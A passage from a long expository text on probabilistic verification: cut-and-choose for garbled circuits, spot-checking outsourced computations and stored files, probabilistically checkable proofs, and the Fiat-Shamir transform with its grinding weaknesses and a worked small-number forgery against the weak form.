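To cheat, the seller now needs every evaluated copy to be faulty and every opened copy to be correct. The buyer tosses a fair coin for each copy to decide whether to open it, so whichever copies she spoils, exactly one pattern of tosses lets her succeed. With *s* copies, her chance of success is therefore almost exactly 2^(−s). It is very slightly higher because the buyer rules out opening every copy, which would leave nothing to evaluate. With 40 copies, her chance falls from 2.2 in 10,000 to about one in 1.1 trillion.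 If the buyer always opened exactly 20, it would be one in 138 billion, as in the last row of the table. Eight copies catch a cheat 99 percent of the time, which may be enough against someone with a reputation to lose.

The second computation still relies on a majority and needs about three times as many copies, but its circuit is small and doesn't grow with the main one. Lindell compared the two methods on AES, a standard cipher, with one party holding the key and the other the message. The newer method reduced encryptions from about 11 million to 3.7 million and traffic by 60 percent, but it needed more exponentiations, which are slower. For very small circuits, under about 200 gates in this example, the older method is more efficient.

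### Who draws the subset, and when

In the 2007 protocol, the seller first sends her circuits and commitments. The two parties then toss coins jointly to choose which circuits the buyer opens: each commits to a random string, then they reveal both strings and combine them. Lindell and Pinkas point out that the buyer could choose the subset alone without weakening the check on a dishonest seller. They need the joint toss to prove that a dishonest buyer learns nothing extra. In the proof, they imagine giving him a fake circuit in place of a real one. The fake must be among the circuits he doesn't open, and nobody could ensure that if he alone chose the subset.

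In the two later protocols the buyer draws the subset himself, before the seller sends the circuits. He enters his choice into a special oblivious transfer that gives him both keys of each pair for the copies he will open and only one key of each pair for the others. The seller can't tell which copies he chose, so the list is a sealed seed, like the dice result that the ledger auditor locked in an envelope on Monday. Once she has sent all the circuits, he announces the list. In Lindell and Pinkas's version he also proves that these are the copies he originally chose by showing both keys for his first input bit in each of them.

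If the seller learns, before sending the circuits, which copies will be checked, she can spoil all the others so that they agree on whatever output she chooses. Lindell's second computation wouldn't catch her, because it depends on a disagreement between outputs, and neither would making 4,000 copies instead of 40. Once she has sent the circuits, the list of copies to check can be public, since it contains nothing about either price.

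The contents of the copies may have to stay secret for longer than the list. In Lindell's protocol, opening a copy reveals both keys for every output wire, and a dishonest buyer could use them to pretend he had caught the seller cheating. The seller therefore learns the list first but opens the listed copies only after the second computation has finished.

The commitment also has to cover more than the encrypted tables. Lindell and Pinkas warn that a seller may be able to build a circuit that works correctly with one set of keys and incorrectly with another. She could open it with the first set and supply the second for the evaluation. More subtly, she could offer the buyer a junk key for one value of his first bit during the oblivious transfer. If he needs that key, he can't evaluate any of the circuits and has to stop, which reveals the bit. The special transfer prevents this because he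 gets the keys for checking and the keys for evaluating in the same step. If she corrupts many copies, he will almost certainly notice, and if she corrupts only a few, the majority output will still be correct.

The seller must also enter the same price in every copy. The 2007 protocol enforced this with extra commitments, and one implementation with 160 copies and 128-bit inputs needed 3,276,800 of them. A single AES encryption took between 18 and 40 minutes. The next protocol eliminated these commitments by giving the seller's keys an algebraic structure that lets her prove she used the same input in every copy.

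### What the copies cost

A survey of secure computation, *SoK* (2025), still gives 40 as the minimum number of copies for one run at the usual level of security. Parties computing the same function many times need fewer copies per run. They make one large batch, open part of it and distribute the rest at random among the runs, so a cheater also needs luck in which runs receive her faulty copies. The saving grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs.

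Garbled circuits have recently been used to connect Bitcoin to other blockchains. Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited to check a complicated proof, so the prover gives the verifier a garbled circuit that outputs a secret if the proof is invalid, and the verifier can use the secret to claim the prover's deposit. *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such circuit takes up 42 gibibytes and needs six minutes of work on a single processor core. Forty copies would take up more than 1.6 tebibytes and need four hours. To reduce these requirements, *BABE* replaces most of the circuit with another kind of encryption.

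*Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) keeps cut-and-choose but reduces the cost of posting input keys on the blockchain. Every copy has its own input keys, so posting them all would be expensive. *Mosaic* makes the corresponding keys in different copies lie on a polynomial of degree *t*, which takes *t* + 1 points to determine. Opening *t* copies leaves the verifier one point short. The prover's later posting supplies the missing point, and the verifier can then calculate the keys for all the unopened copies, however many there are.

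### Which objects can be checked this way

Opening copies uses them up, so cut-and-choose suits things that are easy to make in bulk. It also gives little assurance about any particular unopened copy. If the seller spoils one copy and the buyer opens half, the buyer misses the bad one half the time, whether there are 40 copies or 4,000. The protocols work because they combine the remaining copies in a way that tolerates a few bad ones. A buyer who needed one circuit and picked it from the unopened copies would have much weaker protection.

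The copies also have to be interchangeable, so that any of them could be either opened or used. Lindell and Pinkas describe a protocol called LEGO that relies on this at the level of individual gates. The seller makes a large supply of gates, the buyer tests a random sample, and together they join the rest into a circuit with enough redundancy to tolerate a few bad ones.

A large training run has no such copies. Training a frontier model forty times and discarding half the results would be far too expensive, and the claim usually concerns one model that already exists. If the developer trained a second model by the stated recipe and opened all its records, that would show only that the developer can follow the recipe, since the first run could still have departed from it. The stages of one run aren't interchangeable either, because each starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced.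 But an auditor can open the record of a stage without using it up, as he can with a page of the ledger.

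## How can a few random checks vouch for a long outsourced computation?

A client (the verifier) who rents computers from a worker (the prover) needs a way to check that the worker did the computation, but repeating all of it would defeat the purpose of renting. Re-running a random sample of the steps takes much less computation. It reliably exposes a worker who skipped a noticeable share of the job, but it rarely finds one wrong step among thousands.

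### How many steps to check

Suppose a fraction *e* of the steps is wrong and the client re-runs *k* steps chosen at random. Each check lands on a correct step with probability 1 − *e*, so

```
Pr[all k checks miss] ≈ (1 − e)^k
```

The true figure is slightly lower if he never checks the same step twice. In a job of 10,000 steps with 100 wrong ones, *e* is 0.01. Since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01, 459 checks catch the worker with 99 percent probability. The length of the job doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 checks would also be enough for ten billion steps if 1 percent of them were wrong.

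If only one step in 10,000 is wrong, the same 459 checks include it 4.6 percent of the time. The client would have to re-run 9,900 steps to have a 99 percent chance of finding it.

Very few checks are enough to deter a worker whose only aim is to get paid while doing less work. In TIG, a project whose participants submit large batches of computed solutions, the protocol samples each batch and penalises anyone whose batch fails. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* gives the example of a half-fake batch, which three samples expose 87.5 percent of the time. Even if the only penalty were losing the payment, a worker who submitted this batch would do half the work for an eighth of the expected pay. With a single sample, her expected pay would fall in proportion to her work, so she would earn the same per hour as an honest worker. With two or more samples, she would earn less per hour.

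Some cheats want something other than the fee, though. Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003), in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, also consider a business competitor who joins the project to spoil its results, and one well-placed false answer may be enough for that. Some jobs are also chains, in which each step starts from the result of the step before, so one wrong step can change the final result even if the worker does everything after it correctly. Training an AI model is such a job, which matters for proposals to audit it by replaying stretches of the training.

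### Planting answers the client already knows

Sampling requires the client to know what the worker computed at each step, and often he doesn't. Suppose he has a message and its encrypted form and wants to find the key. He divides the possible keys into ranges and gives each worker one to search. Almost every range lacks the right key, so a worker who reports "not found" without trying any keys will almost certainly be correct.

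The client could give each range to several workers and compare their reports, but this multiplies the computation and fails if the workers collude. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) covers the case in which a majority of workers cheat and the most common answer is false.

Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed a cheaper check. As Szajda and colleagues describe it, the basic scheme works like this:

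1. Before sending out a range, the client picks several keys in it at random and encrypts the message with each. The results are called *ringers*.
2. He sends the worker a list containing the ringers and the real encrypted message.
3. The worker tries every key in her range and reports each one that produces something on the list.
4. The client pays her only if she has found the keys behind all the ringers.

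A worker who tries 90 percent of her range finds all ten ringers with probability 0.9^10, or 35 percent. But if she knows there are ten, she can stop when she finds the tenth, on average after trying 91 percent of the range. The client therefore has to hide the number of ringers as well, for example by varying it and adding dummy entries to the list.

The ringers must also look like real finds, which can be hard to arrange. Suppose the client has only the encrypted message, and the workers are looking for any key that turns it into readable text. To plant ringers, the client would need, for every range, a wrong key that also produces readable text. Szajda and colleagues point out that finding such keys may take more computation than assigning all the work twice.

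They found a way around this for optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The client assigns each task in a small first wave to two workers, compares their answers, and keeps the best routes as ringers for the remaining workers. If the first wave covers 2 percent of the tasks, it is virtually certain to contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best routes. However, a single job takes at least twice as long, because the second wave can't start until the first has finished.

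The client's instructions can still reveal the ringers. If the client asks for routes of certain exact lengths, or anything shorter, the worker can guess that the client already has routes of those lengths. If the client asks for the ten best routes instead, the ringers may not make the list when the worker's range contains many good routes. Szajda and colleagues recommend asking for every route below a cut-off length, although this can return more routes than the client wants.

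### Hiding marker blocks in a stored file

Storage companies can cheat in a similar way. A client who uploads a backup may not ask for it for years, and meanwhile the company can save money by deleting it or moving it to slower disks. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, devised a test that lets him check on the file without downloading it. He prepares the file as follows:

1. He divides it into chunks and adds redundant blocks to each chunk with an *error-correcting code*, so that he can repair a limited amount of damage.
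2. He encrypts the result.
3. He adds random-looking blocks, called *sentinels*, which he can regenerate from a secret key.
4. He shuffles all the blocks in a secret order and uploads them.

To test the company, he names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. The encryption makes sentinels and data look alike, so a company that deletes part of the file will delete about the same share of the sentinels. If it damages only a few blocks, the test will probably miss the damage, but the error-correcting code can repair it.

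Juels and Kaliski give the example of a two-gigabyte file cut into 134 million blocks of 16 bytes. The error-correcting code turns every 223 blocks into 255 and can correct errors in any 16 of them. The code and a million added sentinels make the file about 15 percent larger. The client can then test 1,000 sentinels a day for almost three years.

If the company has corrupted half a percent of the blocks, the chance that the client can't recover his file is less than one in 200,000. By the sampling formula, each day's test should detect this corruption 99.3 percent of the time, but Juels and Kaliski guarantee only 71.3 percent. The guarantee is lower because their proof covers a company that answers inconsistently, and it counts a block as corrupted even if the company returns it correctly almost three quarters of the time. Even at the guaranteed rate, twelve tests bring the chance of missing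 the corruption below one in a million.

The sentinel values don't depend on the file's contents, so a company that knew where the sentinels were could keep those 16 megabytes, delete everything else, and pass every test for three years.

### How secrets wear out

Each test reveals the positions of 1,000 sentinels to the company, which can then keep those and delete their neighbours. The client therefore shouldn't reuse them, and after 1,000 tests he has none left. Ordinary use of the file can also reveal information. Juels and Kaliski note that if the client updates a few data blocks, the company learns that those blocks aren't sentinels and can delete them without being caught, at least for a while.

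Ringers take a lot of computation to find, so the client will want to reuse them. Szajda and colleagues suggest reusing the good routes from the first wave. They argue that the client can combine even a modest number of ringers in enough ways to make them hard for a few colluding workers to identify. But if he gave the same ringer to the same worker repeatedly, she could find it by elimination. She could skip half of 1,000 items and see whether he pays. If he does, the ringer was in the half she did. Ten rounds of this would narrow it down to one item.

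Schemes with much stronger cryptography can also require long preparation by the client. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, describes one for a client who wants the same function computed on many inputs. The client prepares once, and the work this takes depends on the size of the function's circuit. After that, the work of checking each result depends only on the length of the output.

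To prepare, the client makes a garbled circuit, the kind of encrypted program that the house seller made for the buyer, and gives it to the worker. For each new input he sends her the matching wire keys, encrypted with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets her compute on data she can't read. She runs the garbled circuit inside this encryption and returns the keys for the output wires, still encrypted. The client decrypts them and accepts if they are genuine. She can't return the key for a wrong answer because she gets only one key for each output wire.

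However, she can learn the keys if she sees whether the client accepts. She can run any computation on an encrypted key, including one that returns the key unchanged if its first bit is 0 and junk if it is 1. Whether the client accepts then reveals that bit. The garbled circuit stays the same from one input to the next, so she can learn the second bit the next time the function gives the same output. With 128-bit keys, 128 such answers reveal a whole key. Once she has both keys for every output wire, she can make the client accept any result without breaking the encryption.

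The scheme is therefore secure only as long as the worker doesn't learn whether the client accepted. The client can't easily hide this if he pays only for correct results. If the worker learns of a rejection, the client has to make a new garbled circuit, and so repeat the long preparation.

### Committing to every result first

Du, Jia and colleagues (2004), in *Uncheatable grid computing*, took the other approach, in which the client has no secret and the worker commits to everything before he chooses what to check. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, applied it to a search for drug molecules. In their illustration, a client pays $200 for a program to try 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and return the best 100. The procedure is:

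1. The worker computes a score for every fit, arranges all the scores in a Merkle tree, and sends the client the root.
2. The client picks some positions at random and announces them.
3. The worker opens the scores at those positions.
4. The client checks the openings, computes the same scores himself and compares.

In one test with ten billion scores, the client checked 1,000 by recomputing them, or one in ten million. Sending him every score would have taken 20 gigabytes, but the openings took up 0.53 megabytes. By the sampling formula, a worker who had made up 1 percent of the scores would escape detection about once in 23,000 attempts. If she had made up 0.1 percent, she would escape 37 percent of the time.

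These figures assume that an invented score is always wrong. If the worker skips a fraction *e* of the inputs and guesses each of those results correctly with probability *q*, only *e*(1 − *q*) of her results are wrong, and she escapes detection with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *q*))^*k*. In a search for an encryption key, for example, if each result were just "match" or "no match", a worker could write "no match" everywhere and almost never be wrong. She should instead have to commit to the encrypted message that each key produces, which she can't guess without trying the key.

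The second program that Murugesan and Du tested moves one molecule around at random, keeps each move that improves the fit, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. Each step depends on where the last one ended, so they used a modified version of the scheme. To check a step, the client has to start from the committed state before it, run the step, and compare the result with the next committed state. He also needs the random numbers that the worker used, or his own run may end in a different state.

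Having the worker commit first avoids the weaknesses of planted answers. The client can't run out of challenges, because any step can serve as one. He has no list of secret positions to steal, and the worker learns nothing useful from seeing whether he accepts, since she could have run the same check herself.

In return, the commitment has to cover every result. A worker who searches for keys needs to send back only the ones that match, but a worker who commits also has to hash billions of uninteresting results, and either store them or recompute them when the client asks. The client can't check anything left out of the tree. If the drug-search worker computes and commits to every score honestly but leaves the best fit off her list of 100, the client will notice only if he samples that fit. With 1,000 samples out of ten billion, the chance of that is one in ten million. Planted answers work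 better here, because she can't tell which of the good fits he already knows about.

### Public challenges for stored files

A client storing a file can make the commitment himself by computing the file's Merkle root before uploading it. He keeps the 32-byte root and later asks for random blocks with their openings. Schemes that let a client check repeatedly that a server still has his data are called *provable data possession*. *Proof of Replication*, a report from the storage network Filecoin, explains that some of these schemes require a secret to check the answers, while others let anyone check them. It also warns that a server may pass all the tests and still refuse to return the data. Proofs of retrievability, the family that includes the sentinel scheme, deal with this by making the answers reveal pieces of the file, so a client who asks enough questions can rebuild it.

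Juels and Kaliski also mention the Merkle tree, but they prefer a more efficient variant. The client attaches a short code, computed with a secret key, to each group of five blocks. He can test any group as often as he likes, using challenges from a public source of randomness. The choice of blocks doesn't have to stay secret, but the key does, because a company that had it could make up blocks with valid codes.

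Public sampling still misses small losses. In the two-gigabyte example, a company that knew the layout could delete all 255 blocks of one chunk, and the error-correcting code couldn't repair the loss. A test of 1,000 random blocks would detect it about once in 600 times. Juels and Kaliski prevent this by keeping the order of the blocks secret, so that the company can't tell which blocks belong to the same chunk.

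Another solution is to encode the whole file as a single chunk. Suppose the client doubles its length in such a way that any half of the blocks is enough to rebuild it. To make the file unrecoverable, the company must then lose more than half of the blocks, and seven random checks will catch that with 99 percent probability even if it knows the layout. (Juels and Kaliski warn that coding an entire large file at once is difficult in practice.)

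### Making one wrong step show up everywhere

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, applies the same idea to a computation. The worker writes up her work in a redundant form, so that a single wrong step makes a large share of the possible checks fail. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wrote that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software this way. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a survey by Walfish and Blumberg (2015), opens with their remark.

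The simplest PCP treats the computation as a circuit whose wires each carry a 0 or a 1. Every gate gives an equation. For an AND gate with inputs w1 and w2 and output w3, the equation is

```
w3 + w1·w2 = 0   (mod 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0)
```

If the worker claims a false output, no set of wire values satisfies all the equations, but she may find a set that breaks only one. A client who checked a few gates at random would probably miss it.

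Instead, the client tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the left-hand sides of the equations whose coins land heads. If every equation holds, the sum is 0. If one is broken, it adds 1 to the sum when its coin lands heads, so the sum is 1 half the time. The same is true if several equations are broken, whether the circuit has a hundred gates or a billion. With twenty such sums, the client misses the error about once in a million times.

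The client would need all the wire values to compute such a sum itself, so the worker prepares two tables of answers in advance. The first gives the sum, modulo 2, of every possible selection of wire values. The second gives the sum of every possible selection of products of two wire values. Whichever equations are chosen by coin flips, their sum consists of some wire values, some products and perhaps a constant, so the client needs only one entry from each table.

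A dishonest worker could fill the tables with numbers that don't come from any set of wire values. To catch this, the client picks two selections at random and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the two combined (a wire that appears in both cancels out). A table that nearly always passes this test must agree almost everywhere with an honest one. A similar test checks that the second table matches the first, and a few more lookups protect the client from individual entries the worker altered.

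These tables are impractically large. With only 20 wires there are 190 pairs, so the second table has 2^190 entries, or about 10^57. Practical constructions instead use polynomials like those in sum-check, which can make the proof not much longer than a full record of the computation.

The proof is still far too long for the client to download. He can't simply ask the worker for the entries he needs either, because she could make up answers that fit his questions. Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 with a Merkle tree:

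1. The client chooses a hash function.
2. The worker performs the computation, writes the PCP, and sends the Merkle root of the whole proof.
3. The client sends random coins, which determine the entries he will read.
4. The worker opens those entries, and the client checks both the openings and the PCP tests.

Suppose the proof is 2^40 bits long, about 137 gigabytes, and each test reads three bits and catches a false claim half the time. Twenty tests then need 60 openings of 40 hashes each, which is about 77 kilobytes. The soundness error is about one in a million, plus the chance that the worker finds a collision in the hash function. The number of checks doesn't depend on how few steps are wrong, whereas ordinary sampling had to check almost all the steps of a 10,000-step computation to find a single error reliably.

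Building the PCP usually takes the worker far more computing than the job itself. The client also has to specify the whole job exactly, including how the worker selects the 100 best fits. If the client does this, leaving out the best fit breaks an equation, as any other error would.

As in the ledger audit, the coins can be public only after the worker has sent the root. The client sends nothing else after that, and Silvio Micali later removed the need to send even the coins by having the worker compute them from the root with a hash function.

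## Can the prover derive the challenge by hashing its own commitment?

The prover can derive the challenge by hashing its own commitment if a cheat has only a negligible chance of surviving one challenge. It treats the hash as the verifier's random choice and answers that challenge. This works because nobody can predict the hash before computing it. But the prover can privately try as many slightly different commitments as it likes and publish only the attempt that worked, so the method is unsafe for an audit that checks only a small sample.

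Fiat and Shamir proposed the method in *How To Prove Yourself* in 1986. They had designed a way for a smart card to prove its identity to a terminal, whose role they described as "passive but crucial". The terminal sends random bits that contain no information, and only their unpredictability stops a forger. Fiat and Shamir replaced the terminal with a public function, a step cryptographers now call the *Fiat-Shamir transform*.

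### Proving knowledge of a secret exponent

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) gives a simpler protocol than Fiat and Shamir's. The prover has a secret number x and has published y, which is g^x modulo a large prime p. Computing y from x is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from y. The prover wants to show that she knows x without revealing it.

```
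commitment:  a = g^r mod p         (r is random and used only once)
challenge:   c, a random number of t bits
response:    z = r + c·x mod q
check:       g^z = a · y^c mod p
```

Here q is the number of steps after which the powers of g repeat, so exponents count only modulo q. (Schnorr published g^(−x) instead of g^x, which changes only a sign.)

With p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and the secret x = 7, y is 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The prover picks r = 4 and sends a = 16. If the challenge is 3, she replies with 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The verifier accepts because 2^3 = 8 and 16·13^3 is also 8 modulo 23. The reply doesn't reveal x because the random r masks it.

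Now suppose she could also answer the challenge 5 with the same commitment. Her reply would be 4 + 5·7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Anyone who saw both replies could subtract them to get 3 = 2·x modulo 11, and so x = 7. A prover who can answer two challenges to one commitment can therefore work out x.

A prover without x can prepare for at most one challenge. If she guesses that it will be 3, she first picks a reply, say 5, and then computes the commitment that fits, which is 2^5 divided by 13^3, or 18 modulo 23. She passes if she guessed right, which happens with probability 2^(−t). Schnorr proved that no forger can do much better unless x is easy to compute from y.

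A record of the conversation is worthless as evidence to anyone else, because the verifier could have used the same trick to forge it, choosing the challenge and the reply first and then computing a commitment to match. He knows that the commitment came first, but he can't prove it to a judge.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In the hashed version, the prover computes the challenge herself:

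```
c = H(y, a, m)
```

The last input, m, is any message she wants to attach, which makes the proof a digital signature on m. She publishes c and z. A reader uses them to compute the commitment as g^z / y^c, hashes it with y and m, and checks that the result is c. With the sizes Schnorr chose, the signature is only 212 bits long.

The prover now sends one message and doesn't need a verifier to respond. Anyone can check the proof, even years later. The hash also shows that the commitment came before the challenge, which the ledger audit needed witnesses or a newspaper to establish. Choosing a challenge first and working backwards to a commitment no longer helps a forger, because changing the commitment changes the challenge. The hash has to cover the claim, here y, or a forger may be able to choose the claim after the challenge.

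The prover can derive the challenge this way only in public-coin protocols. She has to compute the verifier's messages herself, so she knows the randomness used to produce them. In the hidden-coin proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, the hash would have to choose one of the graphs and a renumbering, so the prover would already know the answer to the challenge. Sum-check doesn't need hidden randomness, because the prover would have seen each random number anyway. She hashes the claim and her first polynomial to get the first challenge, then hashes everything so far to get each later one.

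Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) uses the idea to turn Kilian's PCP protocol into a short certificate for any computation. The certificate consists of the Merkle root and the openings selected by the root's hash. The time to check it grows roughly as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. In Thaler's terms, the certificate is an argument, not a proof.

### Why a forger could also compute the secret

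The usual security argument treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an idealised function that gives an independent random answer to every new input and repeats its answer when the input repeats. Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, showed that in this model anyone who can forge Schnorr's proof can also find x. Suppose we have a program that forges proofs. We run it ourselves and supply the oracle's answers:

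1. Run the forger until it produces a valid proof with commitment a, challenge c and response z.
2. Find the moment when it asked for the hash containing a. It almost certainly did ask, because otherwise it would have had to guess c.
3. Start it again with the same internal coin tosses and the same oracle answers up to that moment. It does exactly what it did before and asks for the same hash.
4. This time answer with a fresh random challenge, and use fresh answers from then on. Repeat this until the forger succeeds again with the same a.
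5. Compute x from the two responses to the one commitment, as in the small example.

If computing x is infeasible, so is forging. Pointcheval and Stern call the central step the *forking lemma* because the two runs start identically and then diverge.

A forger may also have seen genuine signatures, which we have to supply without knowing x. We choose c and z first, compute the matching a, and declare that the oracle's answer for this a is c. Nobody can declare what SHA-256 returns, so this is an argument about an idealised function. Goldwasser and Kalai proved in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that some secure three-message protocols give insecure signatures once a real hash function replaces the verifier.

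The argument is also loose. If the forger makes Q hash queries, runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, the bound on the expected time to find x is 84,480·Q·T/ε. For a forger that always succeeds after 2^60 hashes, counting each hash as one step, the bound is about 2^136 steps. When q has 256 bits, a standard method already finds x in about 2^128 steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a forger, though nobody knows how to build one.

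The theorem applies only if ε is at least 7Q/q. No theorem can rule out forgery by trying one commitment after another, which succeeds with probability about Q/q when challenges range over q values.

### Protocols with many rounds

Schnorr's protocol condenses an older one by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf, in which the prover makes a new commitment and answers a one-bit challenge in every round. With a live verifier, 72 such rounds are as safe as one round with a 72-bit challenge, because a forger has to guess 72 bits either way and one wrong guess ends the attempt.

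Hashing each round separately removes this protection. The forger guesses the first bit, computes the hash, and tries another commitment if the guess was wrong. After two tries on average she has a first round that works, and she keeps it while she looks for a second. She needs about 144 hashes for all 72 rounds, compared with 4.7 sextillion for the single-round version. Pointcheval and Stern therefore describe signatures in which the signer makes all the commitments first and a single hash determines all the challenges.

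A cheating prover who computes Q hashes can raise her chance of success by a factor of up to about Q^μ in a protocol with μ challenges. Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs*, point out that repeating a protocol sequentially does lead to this loss of security.

Protocols like sum-check can't combine their rounds into one, because each message depends on the challenge before it. They need a stronger property called *round-by-round soundness*, which requires a rule that labels a conversation about a false claim as doomed or not doomed at every stage. The conversation must start out doomed, and the verifier must always reject it if it is still doomed at the end. Whatever the prover sends, the next random challenge must have only a tiny chance of changing the label from doomed to not doomed. The 72 one-bit rounds don't meet this requirement,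 because each challenge helps the forger half the time.

Holmgren (2019), in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks*, proved that round-by-round soundness is equivalent to security against a prover who may return the verifier to any earlier point and ask for a new challenge. A prover with a hash function can do this. Round-by-round soundness is sufficient for a hashed protocol to be secure in the random-oracle model but, as Holmgren also observes, it is not necessary.

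Sum-check has this property, since very few challenges can turn a false claim into a true one. In the earlier example with thirty variables, the chance of this happening in any one round is about 3 in 2^61. That is low enough against a live opponent, but a forger with a hash function can keep trying. The forger needs about 770 quadrillion tries, which a thousand processors could finish in nine days at a billion tries a second each. The hashed version therefore needs challenges from a larger range of numbers.

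For many other protocols, researchers had to prove case by case that hashing is safe. *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* (Block, Garreta and colleagues) does so for FRI, a widely used test of whether committed data come from a polynomial of low degree. *The Fiat—Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, ..., Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) covers a broad class that includes protocols based on opening Merkle trees. For this class, hashing multiplies the cheating probability by at most Q + 1, regardless of the number of rounds.

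### Grinding

Even in a single-round protocol, a cheating prover gets one try per hash. She can try many commitments until one yields a convenient challenge, which is called *grinding*. If each try succeeds with probability p, she needs 1/p tries on average, and her chance of succeeding within N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

From the beginning, Fiat and Shamir set a stricter requirement for signatures than for live checks. They thought an error probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, was enough for a live check, because nobody would present a forged passport at an airport with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Even if the only penalty were losing a card that costs a dollar to make, each success would cost about a million dollars. Someone forging a signature can fail undetected and without penalty, so they raised the requirement from 20 bits to at least 72.

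The table shows what would happen in some of the checks described so far if the challenge came from a hash, assuming a million tries a second.

| Check | Chance that one try escapes | Tries needed on average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 steps re-run, 1% of steps wrong | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1,000 drug scores recomputed, 1% invented | 1 in 23,000 | 23,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| Fiat and Shamir's live card check | 2^(−20) | 1 million | 1 second |
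| Usual target for live cut-and-choose | 2^(−40) | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Fiat and Shamir's signatures | 2^(−72) | 4.7 × 10^21 | 150 million years |
| Error of 2^(−128) | 2^(−128) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years |

A large organisation could make far more than a million tries a second, and Schnorr already thought that 2^64 steps might not be enough to deter a forger. The specification of his hashed proof published by the RFC Editor recommends a security level of at least 128 bits. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) shows that a forger with a quantum computer could grind using Grover's search algorithm, and that her chance of success would then grow with the square of the number of hashes. Forging a proof with an error of 2^(−128) would then take on the order of 2^64 quantum hash computations.

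Grinding the ledger takes very little skill. Suppose the hash of the Merkle root selects the fifty pages. The bookkeeper writes her false entries, computes the root, and checks which pages its hash selects. If any of them contains a false entry, she changes the random string attached to some page, without altering any entry, and recomputes the ten hashes between that page and the root to get a new selection of fifty pages.

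If she falsifies only one page, her first try succeeds 95 times out of 100, so she hardly needs to grind. Grinding lets her falsify far more. If 330 of the 1,000 pages are false, a random sample of fifty misses them all about once in 930 million times, but at a million tries a second she finds a suitable root in about a quarter of an hour. The fifty pages the auditor then opens all match the receipts, even though a third of the book is false. A live auditor who chose the pages by rolling dice would almost certainly have caught this.

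### What it takes to make a hashed check safe

A larger sample helps only if the cheating is widespread. To cut a cheater's chance of escaping detection to 2^(−128) when 1 percent of a very long job is wrong, the client has to check 8,828 steps instead of 459. That is a tiny fraction of a job of ten billion steps, but in a job of 10,000 steps, the client would have to re-run about 5,850.

If only one step is wrong, checking a sample of the steps is not enough. Attema and colleagues give the cheating probability for opening ℓ of n committed items as 1 − ℓ/n. Even if the client re-ran 9,900 of 10,000 steps, the worker would need to try only about a hundred hashes to find one that left the wrong step unchecked. An AI developer who let a hash pick a few stretches of a training run for checking could do the same.

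Redundant proofs avoid the problem and so suit hashing well, because one wrong step makes many of the possible checks fail. In the earlier PCP example, twenty tests gave an error of about one in a million and needed 77 kilobytes of openings. A worker could try enough roots to get a false proof accepted in minutes at most, if each new root takes her only a few dozen hashes. With 128 tests, the error falls to 2^(−128) and the openings grow only to about 490 kilobytes.

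The protocol can also make each try take more work, for example by applying the hash function millions of times in a row to get the challenge. Suppose a worker invents a fraction *e* of her results and the client checks *k* of them. On average she needs (1 − *e*)^(−*k*) tries, which is at least *ke* more than the single try an honest worker makes. If one try takes 1/*k* of the work of the whole job, the extra tries take at least as much work as she saved by inventing results, whatever fraction she chooses. For the drug search with ten billion scores and 1,000 checks, computing one challenge would have to take as much work as computing ten million scores.

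An honest worker would hardly notice an extra 0.1 percent of work, but the client might. He has to repeat the slow computation unless the function is quick to check, whereas before he only had to recompute 1,000 scores. The calculation also assumes that the worker wants to save effort, so it doesn't apply to a competitor who wants to slip in a few false scores. If 0.1 percent of the scores are false, she needs fewer than three tries on average, and the extra tries add less than 0.2 percent to her work, which isn't enough to deter her.

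Randomness from outside, such as a dice roll after the worker has published the root, brings her back to a single try without slowing anyone down. But anyone who checks the proof later also needs evidence of when and how the dice were rolled.

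## When have hash-derived challenges failed?

Most known failures happened because programmers left something out of the hash, so a cheating prover could choose it after seeing the challenge. Researchers have found this mistake in dozens of implementations, including one running on the Solana blockchain in 2025. A rarer kind of failure occurs even when the hash covers everything it should. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov demonstrated it in 2025 on a type of proof system already in use, but their attacker must be able to choose the computation that the proof is about.

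### Choosing the public key last

In Schnorr's protocol, the prover shows that she knows the secret exponent x behind her public key y, and she gets the challenge c by hashing y together with her commitment a. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, call this the strong form of the Fiat-Shamir transform. The weak form hashes only the commitment, which lets her make a valid proof without knowing x:

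1. She picks a random commitment a and computes c = H(a).
2. She picks any response z.
3. She solves the verifier's equation for y, which gives y = (g^z / a)^(1/c).

In the small example with p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, suppose she picks a = 6, the hash gives 3, and she picks z = 5. Modulo 23, g^z is 9, dividing by 6 gives 13, and the cube root of 13 is 18, which she publishes as her key. The proof passes because 2^5 and 6·18^3 are both 9 modulo 23.

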